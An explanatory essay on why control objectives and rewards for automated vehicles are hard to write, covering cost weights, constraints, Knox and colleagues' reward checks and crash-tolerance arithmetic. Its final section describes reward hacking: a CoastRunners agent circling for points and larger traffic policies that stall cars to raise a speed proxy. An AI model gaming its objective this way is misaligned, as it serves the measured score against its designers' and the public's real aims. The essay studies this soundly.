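# Why a good control objective is hard to specify for machines that act among people

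## What a control objective is, and when it is easy to write

A control objective is the quantity that engineers build a machine to maximise or minimise, together with any limits the machine must stay within. Autopilots, chess programs and automated vehicles (road vehicles that drive themselves for all or part of a trip) all have one. Much of the mathematics comes from optimal control, a method that Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s for steering rockets. An engineer writes a formula that scores every possible course of action, and a computer searches for the course with the best score. Faster computers have made the search far easier, but they don't help engineers decide what to put in the formula.

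How hard the formula is to write depends on the task. On an empty road with clear markings, one line is enough to describe what people want from a car's steering, which is to stay near the middle of the lane without jerking the wheel. At a busy crossing, a man with a pushchair may or may not step off the kerb, a cyclist is coming up on the inside, a van blocks half the lane, and the driver behind is in a hurry. The passenger still wants to get home, so the formula has to set how many seconds of delay an extra half metre of room for the cyclist is worth. Nobody has written a widely accepted formula for this, but the car still has to act.

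### Costs and weights

Gerdes and Thornton (2016) start from the lane-keeping formula in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter on how ethical principles might enter a car's control mathematics. They divide the problem into a plant (the object under control, here the car), a set of goals, and a controller. The controller chooses the steering, brake, throttle and gear inputs to reach the goals, partly by using a model of how the car moves and partly by measuring its errors and correcting them.

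A cost function turns the goals into a number for each possible course of action, and the controller looks for the course with the smallest number. To score a path, Gerdes and Thornton pick N moments in the near future and predict, for each moment i, the distance e(i) between the car and the path it should be on. They also take the steering angle δ at each moment. The cost J is then

J = C1 × [ e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(N)² ] + C2 × [ |δ(2) − δ(1)| + … + |δ(N) − δ(N−1)| ]

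Squaring makes errors to the left and right count alike and makes large errors count disproportionately, so an error of half a metre counts four times as much as one of a quarter of a metre. The second bracket adds up how much the steering angle moves in either direction, because fast steering keeps the car closer to its path but makes the ride rougher and may wear out the mechanism. The weights, C1 and C2, set how much each measured feature of the drive (called an attribute) counts relative to the other.

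Suppose a car has drifted 40 centimetres from the centre of its lane and the controller is comparing two ways to return to it. The figures are invented, and C1 is fixed at 100.

| | Quick correction | Slow correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre at five moments (metres) | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Sum of squared distances | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Steering angle at the same moments (degrees) | 0, 4, −4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 |
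| Sum of steering changes | 16 | 4 |
| Cost when C2 = 0.5 | 17 + 8 = **25** | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| Cost when C2 = 2 | 17 + 32 = 49 | 30 + 8 = **38** |

The quick correction has the lower cost when C2 is 0.5, and the slow one does when C2 is 2, though neither path has changed. The two costs are equal when C2 is 13/12, or about 1.08. Doubling both weights would double every cost and leave their order unchanged, so only the ratio of the weights matters. It sets how heavily steering movement counts relative to distance from the centre. When C2 is 2, one degree of steering movement adds as much to the cost as being 14 centimetres off centre at one moment; when C2 is 0.5, it adds as much as being 7 centimetres off.

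Physics does not determine which rate is right. Gerdes and Thornton write that the weights may represent real costs of running the system, or may be "tuning knobs" that an engineer adjusts until the car drives as it should. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model does the tuning. It receives a description of the scene, the current weights and a request from the user, sets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10, and then explains the change in simple terms.

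The same weights also do not suit every stretch of road. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) compares a controller with fixed weights to one that raises the weights on position and heading as the road ahead curves more sharply. The adaptive controller deviated from the path by 0.60 metres on average, compared with 0.81 for the fixed one, and its largest deviation was 1.57 metres, compared with 3.24, which is most of a lane's width. It also drove more slowly, averaging 18.2 metres per second against 20.1, so some of the improvement may come from its lower speed.

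### Rewards are costs with the sign reversed

Engineers who train a controller by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, usually maximize a reward instead of minimizing a cost. A reward function gives the machine a number at each step, and the total over one whole drive is the return. Training looks for a policy, the rule by which the machine chooses an action in each situation, that makes the return as high as possible. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a policy's score is its expected return, averaged over the drives it might produce, and that the cost in control theory is this quantity multiplied by −1. In the example above, costs of 25 and 32 become rewards of −25 and −32, so the quick correction is still the better choice. The paper also notes that a flaw in a reward function would be a flaw in the matching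 cost function too.

Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, wrote one lane-keeping task both ways, for a simulated car at 15 metres per second. One controller minimises a cost. Twenty times a second it plans fifteen steering commands, about 11 metres of road, then applies the first command and plans again. The other is a policy trained on a reward in which every term carries a minus sign:

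reward = −2.0 × (distance from path)² − 1.0 × (heading error)² − 0.05 × (steering angle)² − 0.1 × (change in steering angle)²

The two versions are similar but not exact mirror images. Distance from the path outweighs steering change by about 9 to 1 in the cost and 20 to 1 in the reward. The trained policy kept closer to the path, with a typical error 41% below that of the cost-minimising controller, but some of that gap may be due to the different weights rather than the method.

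Reversing the sign gives an exact equivalent only when both formulas add up the same stretch of driving. Tatari's training runs end early if the car strays more than two metres from its path, and a run that has ended collects no more penalties. When every reward is negative, ending the run early could therefore improve the total score. It does not do so here, because a car near the centre line loses almost nothing per step, while drifting out to two metres brings large penalties.

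Tatari found the five weights in the cost by trying three values for each, 243 combinations in all, on the task of recovering from a small initial error. To choose how far to blend the two controllers into one, Tatari needed another score: typical error, plus half the largest error, plus half the average steering effort. A person chose the two weights of one half in that score.

### Limits the controller may not cross

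Some requirements work better as constraints, limits that the controller may not cross whatever it would gain, than as terms in the sum. Tatari's cost-minimising controller, for example, may not turn the wheels more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) or change their angle by more than 0.15 radians between one command and the next. Gerdes and Thornton explain why a very large weight is a poor substitute for a constraint. If a collision is weighted a million times as heavily as a steering change, the arithmetic can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands, and the formula still trades one off against the other. With a constraint, the controller considers only paths that avoid the collision, however sharply the car must turn, and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

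Hard constraints become a problem when no path satisfies all of them, because the mathematical problem then has no solution and the car still needs a command. The usual fix is a soft constraint, which holds whenever some action satisfies all the limits and can otherwise be broken at a very high penalty. Designers can set higher penalties for some limits than for others to determine which are broken first.

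### Six conditions

A short formula with a few weights and limits is enough for lane keeping because the task is unusually kind to whoever has to write it. An objective is easy to write when:

1. people want one thing from the machine, or a few things in the same unit;
2. sensors can measure what people want directly;
3. nothing in the surroundings responds to the machine's choices;
4. the rules are complete and do not conflict;
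5. only one party's interests count;
6. mistakes are cheap and visible.

Lane keeping on an empty road comes close to meeting all of these conditions. People want accuracy and smoothness, which are measured in different units, but the car drives acceptably over a wide range of relative weights, so the exact weighting matters little. Sensors measure the car's position in the lane and its steering angle. The lane markings stay where they are whatever the car does, and the limits on steering do not contradict one another. Only the people in the car have anything at stake. Sensors detect a drift of twenty centimetres at once, and the next command starts to correct it. Engineers can study larger failures in simulation, where they hurt nobody.

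Regulators began with roads of much the same kind. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, calls it a first regulatory step for automated driving. It allows the system to operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. This excludes most of the people who would complicate the objective, but other cars can still cut in, so the surroundings do respond to some degree.

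Board games are the other easy case. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called AlphaZero using only the rules and games against itself. Its objective was the result of the game, scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The rules cover every legal position and determine the result, so nobody has to measure anything or weigh one good against another. A lost game uses only a little computing time, and the loss is obvious at the end. Within 24 hours of training, the program beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go.

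Chess breaks one of the conditions, since an opponent responds to every move. This matters little because the opponent can reply only with legal moves and the program may ignore the opponent's interests. Scoring a draw as 0 is also a decision of sorts, because it makes a certain draw worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Tournament rules settled this long ago by awarding half a point for a draw, so no programmer has to defend the choice. *LORD* (2024), a paper on designing rewards for driving, makes the general point that games come with their rewards, while real-world tasks need experts to design them.

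Driving among people breaks all six conditions, often on a single street. A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can wait, or it can pass with less room than the cyclist would like. Waiting takes minutes and passing adds some risk of injury, and time and risk have no common unit. Knox and colleagues, who surveyed 19 publications on learned driving, list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on everyone outside the car among the attributes that belong in the objective. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that driving depends on context, such as the region, the weather and the kind of road, so a balance that suits one place may not suit another.

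If the car passes the cyclist, it can measure the gap in metres. A good pass also avoids frightening the cyclist, but the car cannot measure that.

At a crossing without lights, a car that creeps forward may make a pedestrian step back, while one that slows early may lead the same pedestrian to start crossing. The controller needs the pedestrian's path to score its options, but that path depends on the option it picks.

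Traffic rules can conflict in ordinary situations, such as when a delivery van blocks the lane beside a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a blocked lane on a two-lane road. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, blocking the traffic behind it. When they softened the boundaries, the car could drive around the obstacle.

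A control objective also has to settle whose interests count. A car that waits for a slow pedestrian to finish crossing delays its passenger and the drivers behind for the pedestrian's comfort. The passenger may have paid for the ride, but the pedestrian has not agreed to anything.

Mistakes in an objective can cause serious harm and still be hard to see. If a weight in a car's objective leaves cyclists slightly too little room, there may be thousands of uneventful passes before one collision. If a cyclist swerves into the gutter after the car has passed, its data may not show it.

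Regulators setting a standard for this kind of driving have not written a formula either. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that such a system must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, noted that the draft set no single numerical threshold and relied on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. An examiner can compare a finished car with a competent driver, but a controller that picks a steering angle twenty times a second needs a number for each option, which the comparison does not supply.

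## Putting many goals into one number

An engineer who cares about ten features of a drive has to turn ten measurements into one number, and in driving the measurements have little in common. Delay comes in minutes, fuel in litres, collisions in counts or degrees of injury, and nobody has agreed on a unit for a passenger's unease. The usual answer is the weighted sum from the lane-keeping example, with more terms in it:

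score = w1 × progress − w2 × delay − w3 × collisions − w4 × discomfort − …

A weighted sum like this fixes how much each goal counts against the others, so the thirtieth minute of delay counts exactly as much as the first, even if the thirtieth makes the passenger miss a train. Each term is also scored separately, so driving at 50 km/h earns the same score on an empty main road as outside a school at closing time, unless someone adds a term for schools. And enough saved minutes will always outweigh a collision, however large the collision's weight.

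Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a sum. Knox and colleagues mention the goal of reaching the destination without a collision. Suppose a drive should score 1 if the car arrives and hits nothing, and 0 otherwise. Let the sum give *a* points for arriving, *n* points for hitting nothing, and a constant *c*. A car that crashes and never arrives must score 0, so *c* = 0. A car that stays parked hits nothing but does not arrive, so *n* + *c* = 0 and *n* = 0. A car that arrives after a collision must also score 0, so *a* + *c* = 0 and *a* = 0. The sum then gives 0 to the perfect drive, which should score 1. Engineers can instead use a constraint or multiply the terms.

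Most published driving rewards don't have weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most common method is to add the terms together. This nominally treats safety and progress as equally important, but in practice the units determine how much each term counts. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second, and subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car earns those points back in two steps, or a fifth of a second. If the designers had recorded speed in metres per second, earning them back would have taken six steps.

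### Progress, the law and the passenger

Before anyone can weigh the attributes, someone has to define them, and Knox and colleagues tried this for three that sound simple.

The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. Suppose one ride service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 0.5, although almost any commuter would choose the second. Counting only arrivals would separate them, but it would give no credit for a drop-off one street early, which a passenger may not mind. The value of a partial trip also depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses much more by stopping short than someone going out for a snack, and the car seldom has this information. Knox and colleagues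 suggest letting passengers tell the car when a trip is especially important.

A designer could account for the law by adding the penalties for breaking it to the sum, but these include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Penalties also leave out the harm to other people, and a designer who adds that harm has to avoid counting it twice if the collision term already includes it. Someone would also have to encode each region's driving laws and penalties.

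Passenger experience is the vaguest of the three. Many people have felt afraid when a driver braked later than they would have, and for a second they couldn't tell whether the driver had seen the car ahead. A collision term misses that fear if there is no collision. A survey after each ride could catch it, but people report their feelings unreliably and would tire of the questions. Whether they book the service again might be better evidence, but it comes too late to show which moment frightened them.

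Some publications in the 2024 review account for passenger comfort by penalising strong acceleration, and others by penalising jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Two penalise hard braking, which may discourage the car from braking when it must. Nine leave comfort out altogether. The existing industry standard concerns vibrations that reach the passenger's spine.

### Eight checks on a reward

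Knox and colleagues also wanted to find faults in a reward before anyone trains a car on it. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward fits the interests of the people it affects. They report that designers usually train a policy, watch it drive and judge the result by eye. So they wrote eight checks and applied them to published work in a survey that first appeared in 2021 and came out in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

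Thirteen of the 19 publications in the survey came from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and were all the team had found there on reinforcement learning for driving when the survey began. The other six came from respected venues more focused on automated driving. The team arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the papers' researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten papers fully described its task.

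| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes, with no guarantee that it does no harm |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts more risk than people do |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that a trained policy repeats because it raises the score |
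| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but not to the score |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the trained policy looks right |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, the step length, how a run ends or how much later rewards count |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning, though missing and redundant attributes can do real damage. Leaving an attribute out treats it as if it did not matter, so a reward with a term for progress and none for comfort does not penalize a policy for throwing its passengers about. Adding every missing attribute may be impossible, so some researchers instead propose a general penalty on the machine's effect on its surroundings. Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty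 shares some of the problems of reward shaping.

Redundancy between reward terms is harder to spot. A self-driving car's reward might have one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover dents in the car, so that damage counts twice. Removing the collision penalty would leave injuries to people unpenalized, and removing the repair penalty would do the same for wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs to the car, and then deleting the last part.

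Official measures of automated driving also cover few attributes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over. Others calculate miles per collision from the state's crash reports. Each figure covers only distance and a count of one kind of bad event, and the two figures can move in opposite directions. A cautious safety driver who takes over early lowers miles per disengagement but raises miles per collision.

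### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two cases under each reward. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They assume that no stakeholder would prefer the crash. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, because in the tenth a collision appeared to be impossible.

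Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. These are the estimates, rounded, with the score for a successful trip alongside:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, reward published with the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with speed in km/h as points | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a precomputed ideal path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
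| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Junction with a blocked view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The survey's appendix prints −515.71 for the last crash. The crowd-driving formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to the results that the appendix goes on to derive.)

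In most of the seven reward functions, the car earns points for every metre or every moment of driving and loses a fixed number for a crash, far fewer than it earns in half a trip. The CARLA reward gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. The reward with the separate motion planner instead penalises a stationary car every second for falling short of its target speed, so a car that stands still until the time limit loses far more than the 50 points it would lose for a crash.

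The estimates depend on assumptions about trip length and speed, and they count later rewards at full value, although most learning algorithms discount them. Knox and colleagues list the assumptions and expect that changing them would not change the overall result. The racing game arguably does not belong in the count, since nobody expects road safety from it. Without it, the count is six out of eight. The survey covers published research, most of it in simulators, so it gives no direct evidence about the objectives used in commercial automated vehicles.

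Arriving safely scores highest in every row of the table, so the wrong ranking would not harm a policy that always arrived. The ranking matters when a policy sometimes crashes and the score is used to decide whether it drives well enough to set out.

### How much risk a score accepts

The third check puts a number on that. Write S for the score of a successful trip, P for staying parked and C for the crash, with C below P and P below S. If the car sets out and has a probability *p* of arriving, its expected score is p × S + (1 − p) × C. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which setting out and staying parked are equally good:

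P = p × S + (1 − p) × C, which gives p = (P − C) / (S − C)

If a car's objective gives 100 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −150 for crashing, the trip has a higher expected score than staying parked whenever the chance of arriving is above 150/250, or 60%. At a 61% chance, the objective favors the trip, even though about 39 of every 100 such trips would end in a crash.

Distance per crash is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, here 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. They cover 15 km, and the failed trip adds 5 km before the car hits something:

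(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 km = 2 × 10 km = 20 km per crash

Only the last two rewards in the table have an indifference point of this kind. Under the other seven, even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. One crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under the reward for the blocked junction, and one every 1.02 km is acceptable under the reward for driving through a crowd, the strictest in the table.

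Knox and colleagues compared these figures with crash rates for American drivers. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive, although they crash most often per kilometre, but it forbids drunk driving. Society's tolerance for risk should therefore lie somewhere between the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers. To estimate the drunk rate, they multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

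The comparison is rough because the human rates count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count any contact. Also, nobody intended a reward for one short manoeuvre in a crowd to be used to approve a car for the road. Still, correcting for these differences would have to close a gap of 2,000 to change the conclusion.

### Why not simply raise the penalty?

When staying parked scores 0, p/(1 − p) equals the size of the crash score divided by the success score. A limit of one crash in 500,000 km allows one crash per 50,000 lengths of the 10 km trip. To meet that limit, the crash score must be 49,999.5 times as large as the success score. The crash score therefore has to change from −150 to −4,999,950, or about −5,000,000.

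The answer also depends on trip length. With the original scores and a trip of 1 km, a crash every 2 km is acceptable under the same objective, instead of every 20. A fixed bonus for arriving therefore allows more crashes per kilometre on short trips. Rewarding distance instead avoids this. If the car earns *r* points per kilometre and loses *K* for a crash, a successful trip of length *L* scores *rL* and a crash halfway scores *rL*/2 − *K*. When these scores are put into the formula, *L* cancels, and the acceptable rate is one crash every *K*/*r* kilometres. With one point per metre, as in the CARLA reward, a standard of 500,000 km per crash requires a penalty of 500 million points.

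An engineer can set such a number, but it gets in the way of learning. A policy that learns by trial and error starts out driving badly, crashing on perhaps one trip in ten. With a crash score of −5,000,000, setting out is then worth about −500,000 on average, while staying parked is worth 0. Even after the policy improves to one crash in 10,000 trips, setting out is worth about −400. Driving beats staying parked only when crashes are rarer than one in 50,000 trips. Long before then, the policy may have learned to stay parked, which gives it no practice at driving. Knox and colleagues call this a conservative local optimum: every small change to the policy lowers the score, although a much better policy exists further away.

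Knox and colleagues do not think that training needs lenient penalties or that the low crash penalties in the survey were sensible. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes without teaching the car to stay still depends on how well the current policy drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner becomes too weak as the policy improves. They would set the true penalty to match real tolerance for risk, then either start from a policy that already drives well or begin training with a small crash weight and raise it in stages to its true value. They did not test this, and they leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

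### Pricing everything in money

One way to combine attributes that have different units is to convert them all to the same unit, and Knox and colleagues suggest money. A drive's score would be the expected change in net profit that it causes, added up over everyone it affects. The sum would need no separate weights because prices would determine how much each attribute counts. They knew of no driving system that used such an objective.

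Governments already put a monetary value on preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a risk of one in 100,000, together they would spend $14.2 million and on average prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, uses this figure of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Such figures are based on the fact that people already weigh safety when they choose jobs and buy products, as the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes.

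Travel time has a price too. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal value of an hour of local personal travel as $21.80. With both prices, a car on the narrow road can decide whether to wait behind the cyclist or pass at once. Thirty seconds of one passenger's time is worth about 18 cents. Dividing that by $14.2 million gives a risk of death of 1 in 78 million. If passing now rather than later adds more than this to the cyclist's chance of dying, the car should wait.

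This calculation is better than a weight of 0.5 that somebody chose because the car then drove nicely, since anyone can look up the two prices and dispute them. But it leaves out injuries, the cyclist's fright and the driver behind, and it needs a probability that no sensor can measure on a single pass. The result also depends on how the analyst classifies those thirty seconds. Federal guidance doubles the value of time spent waiting, which would move the threshold to 1 in 39 million. California's own model uses $16.45 an hour for a passenger on public transport.

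Putting a price on trips and crashes does not guarantee an acceptable crash rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone concerned and an average crash costs $100,000. The value of the trips then equals the cost of the crashes at about one crash every 50,000 km. For that break-even point to be one crash every 500,000 km, the average crash would have to cost about $1 million. The prices determine how much risk is tolerated, so a public that found the resulting standard too lax would have to reject it or change the prices.

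In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued preventing the death of someone under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the agency objected that the evidence came from four surveys, some of them outside the United States, and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also warned that doubling the value could look like a way to inflate the benefits of rules it already favoured. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency applied a lower value to people over 65 in one analysis, and after an outcry agencies stopped using lower values for older people.

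So the Commission has gone back to one figure for everybody, although willingness to pay varies with income and with the kind of risk. This is defensible for a regulator because, as the notice explains, the Commission can still give children special attention for reasons outside the calculation. A controller that only maximises a sum of money cannot do that. Its designer would have to add constraints, or adjust the price of a child's life until the car behaved properly, which is a form of tuning. Prices drawn from people who accept risks for pay may also not suit a pedestrian who is paid nothing.

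Designers can also postpone choosing the weights. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program learns how a range of policies perform on each attribute separately, and someone weights and combines the attributes afterwards. Knox and colleagues suggest this could be useful when a price keeps changing, as fuel prices do, because the car could adopt new weights without retraining, though whoever sends the car out would still have to choose the weights for that day.

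### Normalised terms and a price on danger

The 2024 review extended the criticism of rewards by sorting the terms in published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. It found that safety usually meant one flat penalty for any collision, so a bump in a car park is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some rewards scale the penalty with (speed² + 0.5), which makes the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second 67 times as large as for one at 1 metre per second. Even these rewards give no penalty for a near miss. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, and they consistently left out fuel and running costs. The review proposed ranked rules as one alternative to weights. It also argued that the eight checks need to be automated, since nobody can search by hand for every kind of bad behaviour that a reward might encourage in complex traffic.

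The same research group then designed its own reward and tested it at simulated junctions without traffic lights in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). They divide most terms by their largest possible value, so that the choice of units doesn't accidentally set the weights. The weights follow a ranking, with progress at 1, driving style (speed and lane position) at a quarter and comfort at a sixteenth. The comfort term leaves out following distance because the risk term already covers it, which is an application of the sixth check. The reward has no penalty for running out of time, to avoid teaching the car that a crash is better than a long wait.

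The new part penalizes danger before a collision happens. For a car following another, it assumes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. With the published settings, two cars travelling at 6 metres per second need a gap of about 7.4 metres. The penalty rises as the gap shrinks.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained one policy with the full reward and another with the same reward without its risk term, then tested both at junctions not used in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

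| Traffic density | Collisions without / with risk term | Off the road without / with | Successful trips without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% / 19.6% | 0.2% / 7.3% | 64.0% / 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% / 30.5% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 45.5% / 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% / 38.8% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 36.3% / 48.4% |

The paper reports an average fall in collisions of 21%, which matches the fall in percentage points. Relative to the earlier rate, collisions fell by 38% to 45%. Some of the reduction came from cars keeping their distance, but those cars left the road much more often, which the paper treats as a necessary trade-off. The comparison is with a cut-down version of the same reward, not with rewards published by other groups.

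Dividing each term by its maximum makes the weights visible, but people still have to choose them. If the designers had set the maximum acceleration at 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, acceleration would count twice as much. Some of the earlier conflict between waiting and crashing also remains. Under the driving-style term, a stationary car loses 0.125 points at every step because it is not moving at the desired speed, so waiting for 200 steps loses 25 points, as many as the mildest collision.

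This reward also fails the indifference test. Arriving in the right position earns 50 points, and the worst collision loses 50. If declining the trip counts as 0, and the points collected along the way are not negative, a car that crashed once every one and a half trips would still score at least as well as one that never set out. The reward did produce fewer collisions in training than the version without the risk term, but the crash rate it allows is far too high for a road. Abouelazm and colleagues weighted progress so heavily because the policy might learn never to move if movement earned too little.

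## What happens when a measurable stand-in is optimised

A score can only add up what a car or a simulator can measure, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Jerk stands in for discomfort, and distance from the lane centre stands in for steering quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the written objective in a way its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues think the term is unfair to the machine, which has correctly optimised a flawed score.

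Optimising a stand-in can go wrong even in a game that keeps its own score. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a policy trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. Instead, the trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Unlike the result in chess, which is the whole aim, the points in CoastRunners were a proxy for winning the race, and they worked well enough while the players were people who wanted to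 finish.

### Why a good measure stops working

An engineer might use the number of times a car brakes hard as a proxy for unsafe driving. Ordinary drivers who seldom brake hard tend to look far ahead and leave long gaps, so they probably have few crashes. Their counts are low because they drive carefully, not because they are trying to lower the count.

Now suppose the engineer trains a policy to minimise the count of hard-braking events. At first the easiest way is to leave longer gaps and slow down earlier, which makes the driving safer. Once the car does this well, most of the remaining hard braking is necessary, for a child who runs out or a car that pulls across. The policy can then lower the count only by braking gently for the child too. A low count still correlates with safety among human drivers, but training has now produced behaviour that no careful driver would show, and nobody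 had checked whether the correlation holds there.

A weak search may never find this failure, but a larger network, longer training or finer control lets the search go further, so a better optimiser can produce a worse driver. This is usually summarised as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A heavy collision penalty would prevent this failure, but the designer has to think of it beforehand and do the same for every other proxy in the score.

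### The on-ramp experiment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger optimisation does this. In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A trained policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

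The true objective was a short average commute, with little acceleration to limit emissions. The proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Both measures seem to describe traffic that flows well, but a stationary car affects them very differently. In an example with invented figures, 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway and one automated car is on the ramp.

| | The automated car merges | It stops on the ramp for five minutes |
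|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the automated car | 27 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 27.0 m/s | **28.6 m/s** |
| Average travel time | **37 s** | 46 s so far |

When one of 21 cars stops instead of merging, it lowers the average speed by at most a twenty-first, and the other 20 more than make up for this because they no longer slow down to let it in. But the stopped car's travel time keeps growing, and after 111 seconds of waiting, the average travel time is worse than if it had merged.

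Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes on a proxy, average speed, and then scored them on the true objective, average commute time. The smaller networks merged the automated cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. The larger ones stopped the automated cars so that they never merged. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the people in the automated cars were stuck.

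At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Because the true reward did not decline steadily as the networks grew, an engineer could not have predicted the drop by extrapolating from smaller networks.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes nine faulty proxies, four for traffic and the others for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some gave the right attributes the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others measured the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

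The other tests of stronger optimisation gave less consistent results. In the traffic simulation, a policy that could set its acceleration more finely scored about the same on the proxy and worse on the true objective. The evidence on longer training comes from the Atari game, where both rewards rose for a while before the true reward fell. Varying network size in that game did no harm under either of its two proxies. Under one of them, which rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and earned higher true scores.

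The on-ramp case is also not the best evidence that a good measure can fail when optimised, because speed on the ramp was already a poor guide. Pan and colleagues compared nine proxies with the true reward over 30 runs of a policy, and speed on the ramp was the only one with a negative correlation. The proxies that correlated strongly with the true reward and still led to worse policies are more worrying.

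They also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. On the ramp, two of their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. The third did so 71% of the time.

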